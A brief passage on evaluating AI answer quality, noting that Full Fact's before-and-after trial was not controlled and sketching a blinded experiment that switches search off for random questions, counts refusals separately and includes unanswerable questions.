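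Full Fact's before-and-after trial comes closest to isolating the effect of a good source in use, but it was not a controlled experiment. A company could run one on its own product by switching off search for a random sample of real questions, then having people grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which. It would have to count refusals separately and include some questions that nobody can answer.
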